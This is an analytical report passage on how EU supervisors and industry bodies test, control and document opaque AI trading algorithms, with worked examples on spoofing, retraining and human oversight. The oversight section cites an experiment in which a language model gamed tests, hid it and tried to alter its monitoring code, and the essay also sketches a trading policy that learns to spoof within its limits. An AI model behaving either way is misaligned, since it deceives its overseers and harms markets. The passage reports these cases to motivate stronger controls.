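FMSB's practitioners largely agree with the Dutch trading firms that wanted the AFM to judge algorithms by their orders, which two people can check. They argue that the risk comes from the scope and complexity of the task, not the technique, and that independent limits cap the possible damage regardless of why the model trades as it does.

The AFM says that when an algorithm seems to cause disorderly trading, someone has to explain its behaviour to establish whether it was legitimate. Orders that look the same may have an innocent or a manipulative purpose.

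FMSB's hypothetical case of the two corporate-bond dealers is a good test of both positions. Suppose one dealer's policy has learned to place large orders and cancel them, and it wants to sell bonds with a face value of $1 million. It bids for $4 million of the same bonds, waits for other dealers to raise their prices by 10 cents per $100 of face value, sells, and cancels the bid. It makes an extra $1,000 and does this 20 times a day. (These figures are illustrative.)

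| Control | Limit | What the policy did |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Within 2% of the last price | Bid 0.05% below it |
| Maximum order value | $5 million | About $4 million |
| Maximum order volume | 5,000 bonds | 4,000 bonds |
| Message limit | 100 a minute | 12 a minute |
| Repeated-execution throttle | 50 trades a day before a person must approve more | 20 trades a day |
| Position limit | $10 million | $1 million |

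The policy never comes close to a limit, yet a supervisor would have good reason to suspect spoofing. Judging an algorithm by its output fails here if that means only checking each order against its limits. FMSB recognises this and calls for independent controls that can detect prohibited patterns of behaviour. It also accepts that, under existing rules, such an autonomous policy would raise difficult questions about how to test it and whether its controls are reasonably designed.

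A control that looks for patterns would probably flag the policy, but the dealer might have an innocent explanation. Market makers in corporate bonds often hedge with government bond futures, and a sudden move in the futures price is a good reason to withdraw a bid. The firm can check this by comparing how often the policy cancelled its bid when the futures price moved and when it didn't. Suppose there were 200 sales over ten days, and the futures price moved shortly after 40 of them. If the policy cancelled its bid after 36 of those 40 sales and 144 of the other 160, the cancellation rate was 90% in both groups, so hedging doesn't explain the cancellations. If it had cancelled after 36 of the 40 but only 8 of the 160, the innocent explanation would be much more convincing.

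This test uses only orders and market data, so the firms are right that outputs can supply much of the evidence. But the firm would have had no reason to run the test if nobody had asked for an explanation. The AFM's demand is reasonable if it means explaining what purpose the orders served. Tracing each order through millions of weights would be much harder and would add little in this case. Even a perfect account of the network might show only that the policy cancelled orders because cancelling had earned high rewards in training.

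The AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) warns that building a constraint into a model's objective may not remove harmful behaviour, and that later training can weaken the constraint. Intent matters less in the EU than in American spoofing cases, because orders that give a misleading signal can count as manipulation under EU law even if nobody meant to mislead.

Sometimes the firm will have too little evidence to tell whether the policy was spoofing, as it would with three suspicious sales instead of 200. The safest response is to remove the behaviour anyway, for instance by requiring large bids to stay in the market for a minute after a sale. This rule could cost the firm some money when prices fall, but the firm can test it in a simulator first.

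The AFM is less opposed to output testing than the dispute suggests. In 2023 it suggested that standardised, realistic test environments might help manage opacity. It quoted a 2020 paper by Gary Gensler and Lily Bailey, which suggested that supervisors could focus more on a model's behaviour and outcomes and less on documents about how its developers built it. By 2026 the AFM was also proposing more predictable and proportionate expectations for firms with well-governed AI. Firms could still use opaque models under this approach, but the AFM would scrutinise opaque or high-risk systems more closely.

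### The price of refusing an opaque model

Some firms demand more explanation than any supervisor does. Managers at a British hedge fund in Hansen and Borch's study turned down a model with excellent backtests because nobody could explain it. RTS 6 doesn't require a firm to reject a model for that reason. The fund never traded the model, so nobody knows what the decision cost, but a simple calculation shows when such caution is expensive.

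Suppose a model would earn $10 million a year if its pattern is real and lose $4 million a year, mostly in trading costs, if it isn't. Let p be the probability that the pattern is real. Trading the model has a positive expected value when

10p − 4(1 − p) > 0, or p > 4/14, which is about 29%

Refusing the model costs an average of $3 million a year if p is 50%, but saves an average of $2.6 million a year if overfitting has reduced p to 10%. The managers could have estimated p more accurately from the developers' record of trials, without an explanation of the predictions.

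The fund could also have traded the model at a tenth of its full size. By the earlier formula, distinguishing a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 2 from a worthless one takes about 18 months of live results. A worthless model would lose about $600,000 in that time, a modest cost for the test. For a strategy with a ratio of 0.5, the same test would take 25 years and could cost $10 million. Refusing outright to trade a model therefore makes more sense for slow models than for fast ones.

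A trial does not remove the risk of a rare, very large loss. Hedge fund managers trade with other people's money and would have to explain such a loss to investors. If they couldn't rule out that loss by examining the model's positions, they had a better reason to refuse than discomfort with a black box.

### When a retrained model becomes a new one

RTS 6 requires a firm to retest an algorithm after a material change. ESMA has now largely answered the AFM's question about when a retrained algorithm counts as new. It defines a material change as any modification that may alter the algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. Firms must timestamp, approve and record every such change.

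Firms retrain models to change their behaviour, so nearly every retraining seems to meet this definition. However, ESMA says it would be good practice to "consider retesting" after changes such as retraining, which is weaker than a requirement. A cautious firm would test every retrained version before release, but another might argue that a routine weekly update is too small to be material.

ESMA warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Suppose a firm keeps 10,000 test situations and retrains every week, and each retraining reverses the decision to buy or not to buy in a random 2% of them. Some decisions will change and later change back. After n weeks, the share that differs from the original model is

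d = ½ [ 1 − (1 − 2 × 0.02)ⁿ ]

After 26 weeks, d is about 33%. If the firm retests only when more than 5% of decisions change, it should compare each version with the last one it fully tested. It will then retest in the third week, when d reaches 5.8%, whereas it would never retest if it compared each version with the one before. The firm should also give extra weight to dangerous situations, because a model could keep 99% of its decisions and change only those it makes when a feed is frozen.

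A model that updates its weights after every trade has no weekly release to test. The firm can instead save a copy every hour and run the comparison on it, with automatic limits in force between copies. It can also require the algorithm to return to an approved version once the weights have moved by a set amount, although a small change in weights can sometimes cause a large change in behaviour.

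Firms also have to report which algorithm executed each trade, and the AFM uses this to look for suspicious behaviour. If a firm retrains a model weekly and renames it each time, a year of trading is split across 52 names, and a pattern that would be obvious over the whole year may not appear under any of them. If the name never changes, the supervisor can't tell which version was trading. ESMA describes a similar problem with how firms define strategies, where some might treat many instruments and venues as a single strategy and others might claim to have thousands. A permanent name for each strategy, with a separate number for each version, would let the supervisor follow the strategy over time and identify the version behind each trade.

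### Who is responsible

Supervisors and practitioners agree that a firm is responsible for its algorithms, however little it understands them. ESMA applies this even when the firm buys an algorithm, so the firm has to answer for a fault that appears after the supplier retrains the model. ESMA therefore expects the contract to give the firm access to test results and records, and the power to suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent. The AFM adds that a firm whose suppliers don't provide adequate logs, version control or source data may be unable to reconstruct its own trading decisions, which RTS 6 requires it to do.

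A broker that lets clients send orders directly to an exchange through its systems must apply its own limits to those orders, whatever limits the clients have. If the client isn't an authorised investment firm, the broker alone is responsible for compliance. Like the clearing bank that telephoned its clients about strange trading, the broker carries a risk from models it can't inspect.

FMSB calls for each AI trading agent to have a code owner and a business owner inside the firm, which prevents people from blaming the model for a decision that nobody made. It also wants the people responsible to have alerts, management information and a way to intervene. The AFM thinks authorities should define clear standards of accountability before firms deploy AI trading agents at scale.

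It is less clear what human involvement can achieve. FMSB is reassured that people supervise current trading systems, while ESMA observes that algorithms often turn signals from advanced models into orders with no human intervention. Both can be true, because a person may supervise an algorithm without approving its orders. The AFM's notice *Human involvement and clear responsibility crucial when deploying AI in capital markets* (2026) states the regulator's view in its title, but the report it announced also acknowledges that adaptive models learn at a pace and scale that strain traditional oversight.

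Having a person approve each order is rarely practical. If each of the retailer algorithm's 360 decisions led to an order and a person needed 20 seconds to check it, checking them all would take two hours. In the six minutes available, the person could check only 18 orders, or 5% of them. They would also need a reason to reject an order, and when the model is opaque, the easiest course is to approve everything.

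Having a person watch the algorithm and stop it when necessary is more realistic, but only if that person has information that doesn't come from the model. The AFM cites an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which a language model learned to end programs early so that tests appeared to pass. It then concealed what it had done and tried to change the code that monitored it. The task was programming, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about trading models, but it is still a good reason to take positions and order records from the exchange and to keep the kill switch on a system the model can't alter.

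A human supervisor is a weak safeguard against fast errors but a better one against slow errors. People are most useful before trading starts, when they choose the algorithm's reward and limits, and in the minutes and days after it starts, when they can notice patterns that no limit was designed to catch. A firm that lists "human oversight" as a control should be able to state what the supervisor sees, how long a decision takes and how much the algorithm could lose in the meantime.

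### Records that can replace a full explanation

A firm that can't fully explain a model can still document how it built, tested and controlled it. For self-learning algorithms, the AFM has proposed documenting at least the model versions, retraining history, changes to the objective and human interventions. Adding what ESMA expects and the evidence needed for a replay makes the records fairly complete.

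| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model versions, with fingerprints, retraining dates and training data | Which model sent the order, and what changed before it did | Why training produced this behaviour |
| The reward formula and every change to it | What the owners told the model to pursue | Whether the model found an unwanted way to pursue it |
| Test scenarios, results and a prior definition of unintended behaviour | Whether the firm had tested similar conditions | How the model behaves in conditions nobody tested |
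| Time-stamped inputs, outputs, random draws and orders, including cancelled ones | Whether the data were correct and the model really chose these orders | Whether the choice was wise |
| Pre-trade limits, changes to them and how often each one triggered | Whether the controls worked | Whether conduct within the limits was lawful |
| Interventions, with the time, the person and the information available | Whether staff responded promptly and sensibly | Whether a different response would have been better |

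ESMA expects firms to go through RTS 6 article by article in their annual self-assessment, stating whether they comply with each article and giving reasons. The risk management function is primarily responsible for the assessment, and senior management must approve it. For an opaque model, the section on unintended behaviour should describe failed tests as well as passed ones, because a supervisor has little reason to believe that a complex model passed every test the first time.

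Most of these records are easy to keep but impossible to recreate later. For example, a definition of unintended behaviour written after an incident is of little use, because it will probably exclude whatever the algorithm did.

With a complete file, the owner of the retailer algorithm could show its supervisor that the approved version was running, that its prices were correct and that a replay produced the same purchases. It could also show how often the model had bought in similar conditions during testing, and that the model had not placed and cancelled large sell orders to push the price down. The supervisor would still not know why training had led the model to buy in those conditions, but it could judge whether the trading was orderly and under the firm's control.

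The firm should write that answer directly from the records. The AFM warns that language models can fill gaps in trading data with plausible but false details, and that nobody should treat their output as evidence unless a person has reviewed it and can trace it to the source data. If a language model drafts the report, someone at the firm has to check every price, quantity and time against the log before the firm submits it to the supervisor.
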